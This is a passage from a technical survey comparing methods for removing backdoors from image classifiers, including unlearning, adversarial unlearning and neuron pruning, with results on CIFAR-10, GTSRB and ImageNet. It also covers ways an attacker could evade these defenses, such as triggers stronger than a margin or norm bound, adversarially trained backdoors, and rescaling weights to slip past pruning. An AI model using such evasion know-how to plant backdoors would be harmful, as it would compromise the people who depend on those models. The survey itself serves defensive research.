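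The repair method worked less well on CLIP. With 1% of the ImageNet data, completely removing a backdoor lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

### Logit-margin repulsion

Logit-margin repulsion (LMR), which Yang and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, makes the target class harder to reach. It first trains the model to fail on clean images, as ULRL does, and takes the class that the failing model favors as the target c. It then minimizes the sum of three terms:

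- Cross-entropy on the clean images outside class c.
- α · max(0, z_c − max z_j + m₁), also on images outside class c, where z_c is the logit of class c and max z_j the highest logit of any other class. This term penalizes the model unless class c trails by at least m₁.
- β · max(0, max z_j − z_y + m₂), where y is the true class and max z_j is now the highest logit of any wrong class. This term keeps the true class ahead.

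Finally, LMR removes the last-layer features whose weights to class c changed most, and fine-tunes the model on all the clean images to restore accuracy on class c.

A trigger that raises the target's logit by 2 relative to the others will fail if the margin is 3. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the margin m₁ on a BadNets model at a low learning rate. Plain fine-tuning left ASR at 92.70%. With the first two terms, margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reduced it to 69.57%, 42.77%, 35.97% and 4.84%, respectively. Adding the third term at a margin of 10 reduced ASR to 0.69% with no loss of accuracy.

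The main experiments used 1% of the test set, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Over nine conventional attacks on a ResNet-18, LMR reduced average ASR from 96.80% to 0.53% and accuracy from 95.55% to 95.03%. The largest accuracy loss was 2.2 points, against the Trojan attack. Yang and colleagues also tested LMR on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 models with backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model. After LMR, ASR was at most 1.54%.

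On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, LMR reduced average ASR over seven attacks from 94.18% to 0.68%, while average accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26%. The individual accuracies are all multiples of 1/1,200 and the ASRs are multiples of 1/1,100. This suggests a test set of 1,200 images with 100 in the target class, and so about a dozen classes instead of the usual thousand. If so, the result is weak evidence of how LMR performs with few images per class.

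Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that LMR works with 0.1% clean data on a variety of convolutional networks and vision transformers. The support in their main text is narrower. They varied the number of clean images from 10 to 2,500 for two attacks, BadNets and LIRA, which has an invisible trigger, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% is 50 images. They report an ASR of about 0.5% with 10 images. In the text, they say only that accuracy improves as the clean set grows, without stating the accuracy cost.

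The loss of accuracy could be substantial with 10 images. LMR suppresses the target class and then relies on clean images of that class to restore it. A random draw of 10 CIFAR-10 images contains none from the target class about 35% of the time, and the model could then lose most of its accuracy on that class, which makes up a tenth of the test set.

LMR also depends on correctly identifying the attack's target class. Yang and colleagues report that their procedure always did so, but an attack that causes images from each class to be classified as the next class has no single target to suppress.

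### What is known about trigger strength

Experiments on this family vary the number of clean images far more than the trigger. The budgets for CIFAR-10 are:

| Method | Clean images in the main experiments | Smallest number tested |
|---|---|---|
| NAD, as Lukas and Kerschbaum tested it | 500, 1,250 and 2,500 | 500 |
| NAD, as Yang and colleagues tested it | 100 | 100 |
| FT-SAM | 2,500 | 500 |
| FST | 1,000 | 50 |
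| Repair method of Pick your Poison | 500, 1,250 and 2,500 | 500 |
| ULRL | 500 | 50 |
| LMR | 100 | 10 |

Min, Pham and Sun varied the clean data for ULRL but kept the BadNets patch at 3×3 pixels, the Blended ratio at 0.2 and the amplitude of the SIG wave at 40. Yang and colleagues also kept their BadNets patch at 3×3 pixels while varying the clean data for LMR. Lukas and Kerschbaum say their study offers only limited insight into the effect of trigger size. These experiments therefore can't show whether a stronger trigger requires more clean images.

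Comparing different attacks doesn't fill this gap. On VGG19, Blended had a much higher ASR than BadNets after FST, but the two triggers differ in shape and position as well as in norm. The ranking of attacks can also depend on the network. After FST, Trojan had a higher ASR than SSBA on PreAct-ResNet18 (51.70% against 4.66%) but a lower one on VGG19 (12.20% against 84.28%).

None of these methods searches for a trigger of limited size, so a large trigger cannot evade them the way it can evade Neural Cleanse. Min, Pham and Sun define a backdoor as having a trigger below some size, but no step of ULRL uses that limit. A strong trigger might even help the defender if it gives triggered images features of their own, as heavy poisoning does.

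The attacker can also use a stronger trigger after the repair than during training. In an attack designed by Lukas and Kerschbaum, each poisoned image contained one of a trigger's eight parts, and test images contained several. After their repair with 2,500 clean images, ASR was still at least 35%. The repair had weakened the model's response to each part, but several parts together could still activate the backdoor. LMR could have a similar weakness, because a stronger trigger may raise the target's logit by more than the margin. Testing this would require repairing a model once and then measuring ASR over a range of trigger strengths.

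### Whether the backdoor comes back

A low ASR after fine-tuning shows that the trigger no longer controls the output. But the network may still detect the trigger internally, in which case further training could reconnect it to the target class. This is a practical risk because people often adapt downloaded models to new data.

Min, Qin and colleagues' results give this objection some support. In models with heavy poisoning, they retrained only the last layer on clean images, and ASR fell below 5%. They froze the rest of the network, so every feature that responded to the trigger remained. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment also gives the objection some support, since their trigger still reduced accuracy after the user had retrained the last layers on Swedish signs.

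A model's ASR may change greatly in a later version, as backdoors that depend on compression show. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one such model had an ASR of 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after half its weights were removed. When the model was repaired before the same pruning, its ASR afterward was 27.34% with NAD and 1.54% with LMR. The attacker had designed this backdoor to reappear, so these results don't show how often an ordinary one would.

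The defenders reply that their methods change or remove the features themselves. Min, Qin and colleagues show that after FST, triggered images form a separate cluster away from the genuine images of the target class. LMR deletes the suspicious features from the last layer and keeps them at zero during the final fine-tuning. In a sample of 2,000 triggered images, all were misclassified at first, 420 were still misclassified before the final fine-tuning, and 387 after it. In the Blended example, ULRL's ASR also stayed low for another 12 passes after falling to 0.49%.

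This is weak evidence that the backdoor is permanently gone, because in both cases the extra training used the same clean images as the repair. Once the model fits those images, they provide little gradient, so a dormant backdoor would probably stay dormant. Yang and colleagues claim that LMR prevents reactivation during subsequent training, but their recovery stage supports this only for training on images LMR has already used.

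Training the repaired model on new clean images or a new task would be a harder test. Another is to add a few poisoned images to the training data and count how many it takes to restore the backdoor. Even a model that never had a backdoor will learn one from enough poisoned images, so the evaluator should also train a clean model on the same images. If the repaired model learns the backdoor from far fewer images than the clean model does, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place.

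## Removing a backdoor by adversarial unlearning

Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak defense because clean images do not activate the backdoor. Adversarial unlearning searches for a change to the images that activates it, then trains the model to label the changed images correctly. The search usually limits the size of the change, so it can miss a trigger that exceeds the limit.

### The minimax problem

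The best-known method of this kind is I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning). Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, define the repaired model as the solution to this problem:

minimize over θ: the maximum of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

Here θ is the model's weights, (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n clean images and their labels, L is the loss, and C is the norm bound. The inner step looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the average loss, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss.

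The inner step adds the same δ to every image, as a fixed trigger would, whereas standard adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each image. It raises the loss on the correct labels without targeting a particular class, so the defender does not need to know the backdoor's target or repeat the search for every class. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, the maximum loss is at least the loss on the unchanged images. If the maximum is close to zero, the model therefore classifies those images correctly with or without any perturbation inside the bound, though this does not guarantee the same for other images.

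One round of I-BAU goes as follows:

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Add δ to all the clean images and take several gradient steps on δ that raise the average loss, keeping its norm within C.
3. Estimate how this δ would change if the weights changed slightly.
4. Combine that estimate with the ordinary gradient on the perturbed images, and update the weights.

The combined gradient in step 4 is the implicit hypergradient. It has two parts:

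(direct effect of the weights on the loss) + (effect of the weights on δ) × (effect of δ on the loss)

Adversarial training normally uses only the direct effect. That is correct if the inner step has found the true maximum, but a few gradient steps rarely find it. I-BAU also includes the indirect effect, which arises because changing the weights changes the perturbation the search would find. Computing the effect of the weights on δ exactly would require inverting a very large matrix, so Zeng and colleagues approximate it with a few iterations of a numerical solver. Their formula also assumes that the loss is already flat in δ. The indirect effect would then be zero, so whenever the correction is nonzero, it is only approximate.

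One experiment compared I-BAU with a simpler procedure that alternates between finding a universal perturbation and training against it. Over 20 runs on a BadNets model, the simpler procedure lowered the attack success rate (ASR) slowly and erratically, while a single I-BAU update was enough to stop the attack. But the simpler procedure also found its perturbation differently, by adding up perturbations made for individual images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from I-BAU's hypergradient.

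In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues used a small VGG network, a poisoning rate of 20% and 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASR of seven single-target attacks from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%, and accuracy fell by about one to three points. They report each of these results at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had fallen about as far as that of the best competing defense, a stopping point that a real defender would not have.

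### What the norm bound includes

Zeng and colleagues set C to 10 in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A k×k patch that changes every value by the full amount has an L2 norm of k√3, so it is easy to work out what each bound allows on a 32×32 color image:

| L2 bound | Equal change to every value | Largest full-contrast square patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | None |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1×1 |
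| 5 | 0.09 | 2×2 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 5×5 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 11×11 |

The earlier estimate for blended triggers gives an average L2 norm of about 4.5 at a blend ratio of 0.2, well within a bound of 10. The norm would reach that bound at a ratio of about 0.44, so most standard test attacks do not count as strong triggers for I-BAU.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU with different bounds on a traffic-sign (GTSRB) model with a Trojan watermark trigger, whose norm is 8.739 when measured against a black image. They used bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and also ran it with no limit except the range of pixel values, averaging five runs per setting. They report that the defense was effective when the bound exceeded the trigger's norm, with little effect on clean accuracy, and therefore recommend a large bound.

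This supports choosing a bound above the trigger's norm when that norm is known, but the evidence comes from one trigger on one dataset, GTSRB. The same paper finds that accuracy is insensitive to tuning on GTSRB and very sensitive to it on CIFAR-10, so a loss of accuracy was least likely to appear on GTSRB.

Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU on two CIFAR-10 models without a norm bound. Against the image-warping attack WaNet, ASR fell from 99.62% to 10.80% and accuracy from 94.36% to 92.86%. In the other test, the attacker replaced the whole image with a Hello Kitty picture, which is as large as a trigger can be. ASR fell from 100% to 0%, and accuracy from 83.82% to 82.12%. But every triggered input in that test is the same picture, so ASR can only be 0% or 100%. The result therefore shows only that the model stopped assigning that one picture to the target class.

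These accuracy losses are small, but neither test repeats the repair with a tighter bound, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from using a wide one. There is reason to expect some loss from a wide bound, because an unlimited perturbation could turn every image almost white, and the outer step would then train the model to give ten different labels to nearly identical inputs. An L2 bound of 10 is too small to change the images that much.

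### Triggers outside the bound

Neural Cleanse often found small substitutes for large triggers, and I-BAU's inner step may do the same when the trigger lies outside the bound. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, present further evidence that such substitutes exist. They made adversarial examples by slightly perturbing each image to cause any misclassification, without favoring a particular class. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, but on backdoored models, at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's target class.

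The adversarial images also resembled triggered ones in the network's features. For a Blended trigger, the average distance between the features of adversarial and triggered images was 124.22 when the adversarial images came from a clean model and 75.09 when they came from the backdoored one. For WaNet, the distances were 48.13 and 15.85.

Mu and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers with an additive trigger, at least a certain share of an adversarial perturbation points in the trigger's direction. This minimum rises with the trigger's norm, which suggests that a strong trigger should be easier for a small perturbation to imitate. They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but their formula never guarantees a share above 0.38, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is still far more than chance, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically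 overlap by about 0.02.

Even if the inner step finds the trigger's direction, the repair may protect only against weak versions of the trigger. Suppose that moving along this direction raises the target's logit by w per unit of L2 norm, and that the target's logit is 4 below the true class's on a clean image. With a bound of 10, perturbations along this direction no longer change the prediction once w is below 0.4, so the outer step may stop reducing w. If w ends at 0.3, a perturbation of norm 10 adds only 3 and fails, but a trigger of norm 20 adds 6 and still works. This is only a possibility, because real networks are not linear and training may push w much lower. Testing it would require increasing the trigger's norm at a fixed bound, but the GTSRB experiment varies only the bound.

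An attacker can also try to make sure that no small perturbation activates the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Neural Polarizer*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models while training them adversarially, which makes a model resist small changes. They then applied I-BAU and compared the results with those for ordinary backdoored models:

| Attack | ASR after I-BAU, ordinary training | ASR after I-BAU, adversarial training |
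|---|---|---|
| Blended | 26.82% | 30.43% |
| Input-aware (IAD) | 0.02% | 71.12% |
| Low-frequency trigger (LF) | 11.99% | 94.30% |
| SSBA | 2.89% | 24.54% |

I-BAU did worse on all four, as expected if it relies on small perturbations that activate the backdoor. For the low-frequency trigger, ASR and accuracy were the same to two decimals before and after the defense, so I-BAU may not have changed that model at all. The adversarially trained models were only 84% to 86% accurate, though, compared with 93% to 94% for the ordinary ones, so a buyer with a high accuracy requirement might reject the attacker's model.

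### How few images weaken the inner step

Like the search in Neural Cleanse, I-BAU's inner step can miss the backdoor when it has only a few images. It can instead combine several perturbations that each fool the model on one image.

To see how the number of images matters, suppose as a simplification that each image's loss rises fastest in its own direction, and that these directions are at right angles to each other. A perturbation of norm C tailored equally to all n images moves each one a distance of C/√n along its own direction. With C = 10, this is 0.14 for 5,000 images, 1.4 for 50 and 3.2 for ten. All the images share the trigger's direction, so a perturbation along it moves each one the full distance of 10. The backdoor's advantage over the tailored perturbations is therefore a factor of √n, which is about 71 with 5,000 images but only about 3 with ten. Raising the bound on the norm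 also makes the tailored perturbations stronger.

If the inner step finds such a combination, the outer step trains the model to resist changes that have nothing to do with the trigger. This could reduce accuracy and leave the backdoor in place.

Zeng and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the repaired model can do on new images than on the ones it was trained on. For linear models, the limit includes a term proportional to (χ + C)/√n, where χ is the largest norm of any image, so widening the bound C or using fewer clean images weakens the guarantee. Another term depends only on n. At 95% confidence, it allows an additional error of 5 percentage points with 5,000 images and 37 points with 100. With ten images, it allows more than 100 points, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The limit for neural networks, as printed, includes a constant that grows with √n and cancels the improvement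 that Zeng and colleagues say comes from more images.

On a ResNet-18 repaired with I-BAU, the measured gap between training and test error on triggered images fell from 1.67 points with 500 clean images to 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000.

They also tested smaller clean sets on a CIFAR-10 model with a Trojan watermark, which had an accuracy of 84.92% and an ASR of 99.96% before the repair:

| Clean images | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
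|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.58% | 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.00% |

In this test, the shortage of data lowered accuracy by eight points at 100 images but did not restore the backdoor. With the same 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 99.92%.

Zhu and colleagues got much worse results for I-BAU on a PreAct-ResNet18 with a poisoning rate of 10%. Each cell gives accuracy and then ASR:

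| Attack | 2,500 images | 500 images | 250 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.43%, 4.48% | 65.41%, 7.74% | 66.05%, 2.02% | 64.60%, 22.10% |
| SSBA | 86.53%, 2.89% | 84.21%, 17.73% | 76.84%, 51.90% | 67.48%, 98.37% |
| LF | 88.92%, 11.99% | 83.91%, 19.34% | 70.12%, 99.42% | 70.26%, 99.31% |

With 50 images, the SSBA and LF models lost more than 20 points of accuracy and kept their backdoors. This is consistent with the inner step fitting the images instead of finding the trigger. However, nobody examined the perturbations, and ordinary overfitting could also explain the loss of accuracy.

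The two sets of tests differ in attack, network and poisoning rate, and Zhu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They report running I-BAU for only five passes through the data in their timing test, which may be too few for some models. Still, their results with 250 images are enough to reject a general claim that I-BAU works with 100.

On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU left an average ASR of 69.09% over eight attacks even with 5,000 clean images, which is only 25 per class. The images also have four times as many values as those in CIFAR-10, so a fixed L2 bound allows only half as large a change to each value. Either factor could have contributed, but trigger size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since I-BAU also failed against BadNets, with an ASR of 95.92%.

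### A separate perturbation for each image

Some later methods do not use a single shared perturbation. Progressive backdoor erasing, which Mu and colleagues based on their observation, finds a separate pixel perturbation for each image. It fine-tunes the model on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then on the unperturbed images to restore accuracy. If most adversarial examples activate the backdoor, the first step is close to retraining on triggered images with correct labels.

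With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the ASR of five attacks to between 0.46% and 1.39%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. However, Mu and colleagues chose a different perturbation bound for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this, so these results may be better than the method would achieve in practice.

The method can also work without any trusted images if the defender has the poisoned training set. It starts with a random sample of that set and uses it to repair the model as well as it can. It then compares the repaired model's logits with the original model's on every training image. The images on which the two models agree most are probably clean, so they form the sample for the next round. The sample grows from 10% or 20% of the data to 70% over successive rounds.

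On CIFAR-10, this version left an ASR of 11.30% for BadNets and less than 2% for the other four attacks. Mu and colleagues suggest that BadNets needs only a few poisoned images to plant a backdoor, so any that end up in the sample do more harm. On GTSRB, ASR for BadNets was 12.31%, and accuracy fell from 99.02% to 90.13%. The results for the input-aware attack are identical with and without trusted images on both datasets, so they probably come from the same run and are little evidence of what the trusted images contribute.

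Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), a method from 2023, also perturbs pixels separately for each image. It looks for perturbations that cause the backdoored model and the copy being repaired to make the same mistake, then trains the copy until the two models no longer share those mistakes. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tested SAU with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced average ASR over six attacks from 99.71% to 1.14%, the lowest of the nine methods they compared. Average accuracy fell from 93.73% to 89.96%, and for BadNets it fell by eight points. This is good evidence that SAU removes backdoors with 2,500 clean images, but it doesn't show whether SAU would work with 50.

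### The neural polarizer

The neural polarizer reduces the number of weights that must be learned from the clean images. Zhu and colleagues freeze the backdoored model and insert one linear layer, a 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalization, near the end of the network. The layer starts as the identity function, so it changes nothing before training. With 512 channels, it has about 263,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in all of ResNet-18.

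For each clean image, the method takes the wrong class with the highest score and searches for a pixel perturbation that pushes the image toward it. The L2 bound is 3 on CIFAR-10 and 6 on Tiny ImageNet, which allows the same average change per value on both. It then trains the new layer with three aims:

- to keep the correct label on the unperturbed image,
- to lower the probability of the wrong class on the perturbed image,
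- to restore the correct label on the perturbed image.

With 50 clean images on CIFAR-10, the neural polarizer left an ASR of 0.20% for BadNets, 8.97% for SSBA and 10.83% for LF. Accuracy was between 86.91% and 89.48%, a drop of three to five points. I-BAU left the same three backdoors with ASRs of 22% to 99%. The neural polarizer may do better because it trains fewer weights, but its perturbations and loss function also differ from I-BAU's.

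Zhu and colleagues tested the perturbations separately, by keeping the added layer and changing only how they searched. The table shows the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | One perturbation for all images, no target class | One per image, no target class | One per image, toward the likeliest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 10.77% | 3.86% | 0.41% |
| LF | 75.42% | 17.24% | 0.21% |
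| SSBA | 52.36% | 14.22% | 2.77% |
| Trojan | 38.11% | 11.43% | 6.51% |

I-BAU uses a single perturbation for all images, the kind that did worst here. But when Zhu and colleagues gave the search the true target class, this kind of perturbation reduced ASR to 0.03% for Blended and 0.01% for LF. The difficulty seems to be finding the backdoor without knowing its target class.

The results for Blended are also evidence that training against smaller perturbations can remove a somewhat larger trigger, if the polarizer's bound of 3 applies to pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale. At the usual ratio of 0.2, the trigger's average norm would be about 4.5, yet the method almost eliminated the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the trigger's strength, so the results don't show how much larger it could be.

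### Searching in latent features

Iwahana and colleagues avoid pixels altogether and search in the network's latent features, the values just before the last layer. A trigger changes these features, and the difference between a triggered and a clean image is known as the trigger-activated change. The defender cannot measure it without the trigger, so the method uses the smallest change that would have the same effect. For each class k, it finds the shift s that solves

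minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (φ(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0 for every clean image i and every other class j

where φ(xᵢ) stands for the features of image i and w_k for the last-layer weights of class k. The constraints require that class k score at least as high as every other class once s has been added. Because the last layer is linear, this problem has a single best solution that a standard solver can find. A search in pixels may stop at a poor one.

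The method then flags a class if the L2 norm of its shift is enough standard deviations below the mean over all classes. Finally, it fine-tunes the model to classify the clean images correctly, both with and without the flagged class's shift added to their features.

On CIFAR-10, the target class lay between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean across the six attacks, while the lowest class of a clean model lay 1.48 below. The threshold was 2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where the lowest class of a clean model lay 2.45 below. A defender would therefore need clean models trained on similar data to set the threshold. With five or fewer classes, no class can lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would never flag a class.

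With 5% clean data, the method reduced average ASR on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 2.43% and left accuracy at 92.24%, more than two points above SAU's. Most of the remaining ASR came from BadNets, at 10.88%. On GTSRB, the method's average ASR was 2.39%, compared with 0.09% for SAU, though SAU's accuracy was slightly lower.

As with Neural Cleanse, fewer images could bring the norms of clean classes closer to that of the target class. The method also computes the shift for each pair of classes from the most demanding image, and a small sample is likely to miss the most demanding ones.

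The defense sets no bound on the shift in advance, and it can handle a trigger that changes every pixel if the features change only a little. But Iwahana and colleagues assume that triggers are small and therefore change the features only slightly. A strong trigger may shift the features much further than the minimum needed to reach the target class. The fine-tuned model has learned to withstand only that minimum shift, so a stronger trigger could still succeed unless fine-tuning has also weakened the network's response to it.

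## Removing a backdoor by pruning or masking neurons

Pruning switches off the neurons that respond to the trigger and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In image classifiers, it usually removes channels, each of which is one filter of a convolutional layer together with its output. A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 channels and 11 million weights, so deciding which channels to keep is a much smaller problem than retraining every weight.

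Pruning or masking works only if a small group of neurons carries the backdoor and contributes little to ordinary predictions. Min, Pham and Sun assume this in their definition of a backdoor, which requires a small set of neurons that produce the target class when active. A backdoor spread over many neurons would not meet that definition.

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measure how much a channel contributes to the backdoor by its trigger-activated change (TAC), averaged over many images. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had a much higher TAC than the others. Defenders cannot compute TAC, so each pruning method uses a substitute.

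### Finding the neurons with clean images

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, assumes that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes the rest. The method misses a backdoor whose neurons also respond to clean images, as seems to happen when the attacker poisons only 1% of the data.

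*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. It multiplies the weights of each neuron by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ lie between −ε and ε, and searches for the values that most increase the loss on clean images. The detector BAN perturbs neurons in the same way. ANP then looks for a mask m, with one entry per neuron, that solves

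minimize over m: α · L(m ∘ w, b) + β · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ∘ w, (1 + ξ) ∘ b)

where w and b are the weights and biases, ∘ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by the same number, and an entry of 0 removes the neuron. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, and the second preserves it under the worst perturbation. Batch normalization would cancel a change in the weights, because it rescales each channel's output to a standard mean and variance. In networks that use it, ANP perturbs the scale and shift of the normalization instead.

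ANP relies on its perturbation activating the backdoor. Chai and Chen (2022) checked this on a BadNets model in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*. When ANP had plenty of clean images, the perturbed model predicted the target class far more often than any other. With ten images, its predictions were spread evenly over the classes, so the perturbation no longer activated the backdoor.

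*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) presents RNP, which, like ULRL and logit-margin repulsion, first trains the model to fail on clean images. The damaged model tends to predict the target class for every clean image, which suggests that the backdoor survives the loss of ordinary recognition. RNP then restores the filters using the same images. Finally, according to Iwahana and colleagues, it prunes the neurons that matter least to this recovery.

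### Finding the neurons without data

Zheng and colleagues' own method, channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), uses only the model's weights. The Lipschitz constant of channel k is the smallest number Cₖ for which

‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ Cₖ · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images, where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output and the norms are L2 norms. A channel with a large constant can respond strongly to a small change in the image, as a trigger detector should.

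The exact constant is hard to compute, but it cannot exceed the norm of the channel's own weights multiplied by the norms of all the earlier layers. The factor for the earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP compares only the channels' own norms, σₖ. It removes channel k if

σₖ > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and u is the method's only setting.

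Suppose a layer has 64 channels. The ordinary ones have norms with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each backdoor channel has a norm of 2.0. The cutoff then depends on how many backdoor channels there are:

| Backdoor channels | Mean of the layer | Standard deviation | Cutoff at u = 3 | Cutoff at u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 1.75 | 2.21 |
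| 7 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 2.74 |

CLP removes a single backdoor channel at either setting of u. With three backdoor channels, it succeeds only at u = 3, and with seven it removes none, because the outliers inflate the standard deviation used to set the cutoff. If k of n channels share the same high norm, they can lie at most √((n − k)/k) standard deviations above the mean, however large that norm is. For seven channels out of 64, this limit is 2.85, which is below the cutoff of 3. A cutoff based on the median, like the one in Neural Cleanse, would still flag all seven.

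On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with u = 3, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy fell by 0.67 points. On Tiny ImageNet with u = 5, ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The highest remaining ASR in either test was 9.88%, for an attack with input-specific triggers (IAD). The method needs no images and takes three seconds on an ordinary processor.

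But u is harder to choose without clean images, because the defender cannot check whether the chosen value has damaged the model. The best value for a VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for other networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 as a general range.

CLP's score also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU activations, halving a channel's output and doubling the next layer's weights on it leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the channel's σₖ. An attacker who delivers the finished weights could use this rescaling to bring a backdoor channel below the cutoff. ANP doesn't have this weakness, because it changes each neuron in proportion to its current scale.

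### Where CLP fails

Iwahana and colleagues also tested CLP on ResNet-18 models with a poisoning rate of 10%, and got much worse results. Each cell gives the ASR after pruning, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.10%, −2.5 | 92.98%, −1.3 | 0.25%, −26.9 |
| Trojan | 1.19%, −10.0 | 0.18%, −1.4 | 0.22%, −2.0 |
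| Blended | 30.46%, −3.2 | 99.41%, −1.6 | 9.52%, −8.0 |
| WaNet | 100%, −83.2 | 100%, −73.4 | 0.63%, −14.2 |
| IAD | 7.39%, −3.4 | 7.85%, −1.3 | 0.19%, −3.2 |
| LIRA | 3.86%, −5.7 | 11.32%, −1.8 | 0.24%, −3.4 |

The BadNets and Blended backdoors remained almost intact on GTSRB. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy instead fell to 10.23%, about what a model gets by assigning every image to one class. The model was broken, so its 100% ASR doesn't show whether the trigger still works.

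Iwahana and colleagues kept CLP's cutoff u at 3 throughout, although Zheng and colleagues had used 5 on Tiny ImageNet. A higher cutoff would have removed fewer channels and might have avoided some of the accuracy loss on that dataset. It would not have helped on GTSRB, where backdoors survived because CLP removed too few channels.

Both groups used u = 3 on CIFAR-10, so the setting doesn't explain the difference on that dataset. Zheng and colleagues had reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.38%, Blended to 1.90% and WaNet to 0.56%. CLP uses no clean images, so the difference must come from the backdoored models or the implementation. For example, Zheng and colleagues used a 3×3 patch as the BadNets trigger, while Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower. A defender who relies on CLP should therefore test it on several models trained in different ways.

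The other pruning methods were no more consistent. The table shows average accuracy and ASR over the same six attacks, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set for every method except CLP:

| Dataset and network | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73%, 99.71% | 93.48%, 19.57% | 89.88%, 49.34% | 93.56%, 62.65% | 75.73%, 29.33% |
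| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.20%, 99.54% | 91.39%, 13.63% | 33.81%, 24.96% | 57.60%, 41.03% | 50.41%, 9.77% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.23%, 98.95% | 94.83%, 65.36% | 84.20%, 59.39% | 87.60%, 14.45% | 80.75%, 51.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 62.16%, 99.82% | 58.45%, 33.35% | 36.88%, 80.92% | 53.77%, 11.24% | 52.56%, 1.84% |

The averages combine very low and very high ASRs. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fine-pruning left BadNets at 100% but reduced every other attack to 14% or less. RNP reduced BadNets to 6.90% and IAD to 1.27% but left the other four above 87%. Iwahana and colleagues fixed one pruning threshold per dataset for ANP and RNP, and a threshold that works against one attack can evidently fail against another. They were comparing these methods with their own, so more careful tuning might have improved the figures, but a defender cannot use ASR to guide that tuning.

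### Adversarial weight masking

Adversarial weight masking (AWM), which Chai and Chen designed for very small clean sets, changes two parts of ANP. It gives every weight its own mask value between 0 and 1, and it perturbs the images instead of the neurons. The procedure is:

1. Set every mask value to 1, which leaves the network unchanged.
2. Start with Δ = 0 and take several gradient steps that increase the loss when the same Δ is added to all the clean images. If the L1 norm of Δ exceeds a bound τ, scale it down to τ.
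3. Take several gradient steps on the mask m to minimize α · L(clean images) + β · L(images with Δ added) + γ · ‖m‖₁, and keep every mask value between 0 and 1.
4. Search for a new Δ against the masked network, and repeat.

As printed, the algorithm has the wrong sign in both updates. The step on Δ would lower the loss, and the step on the mask would raise it.

Step 2 is close to I-BAU's search for a universal perturbation. In the repair that follows, I-BAU can change the weights freely, while AWM multiplies each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1, which can shrink the weight but not enlarge it or reverse its sign. When the repair uses only ten images, this restriction limits how far the network can drift from what it learned on the full training set.

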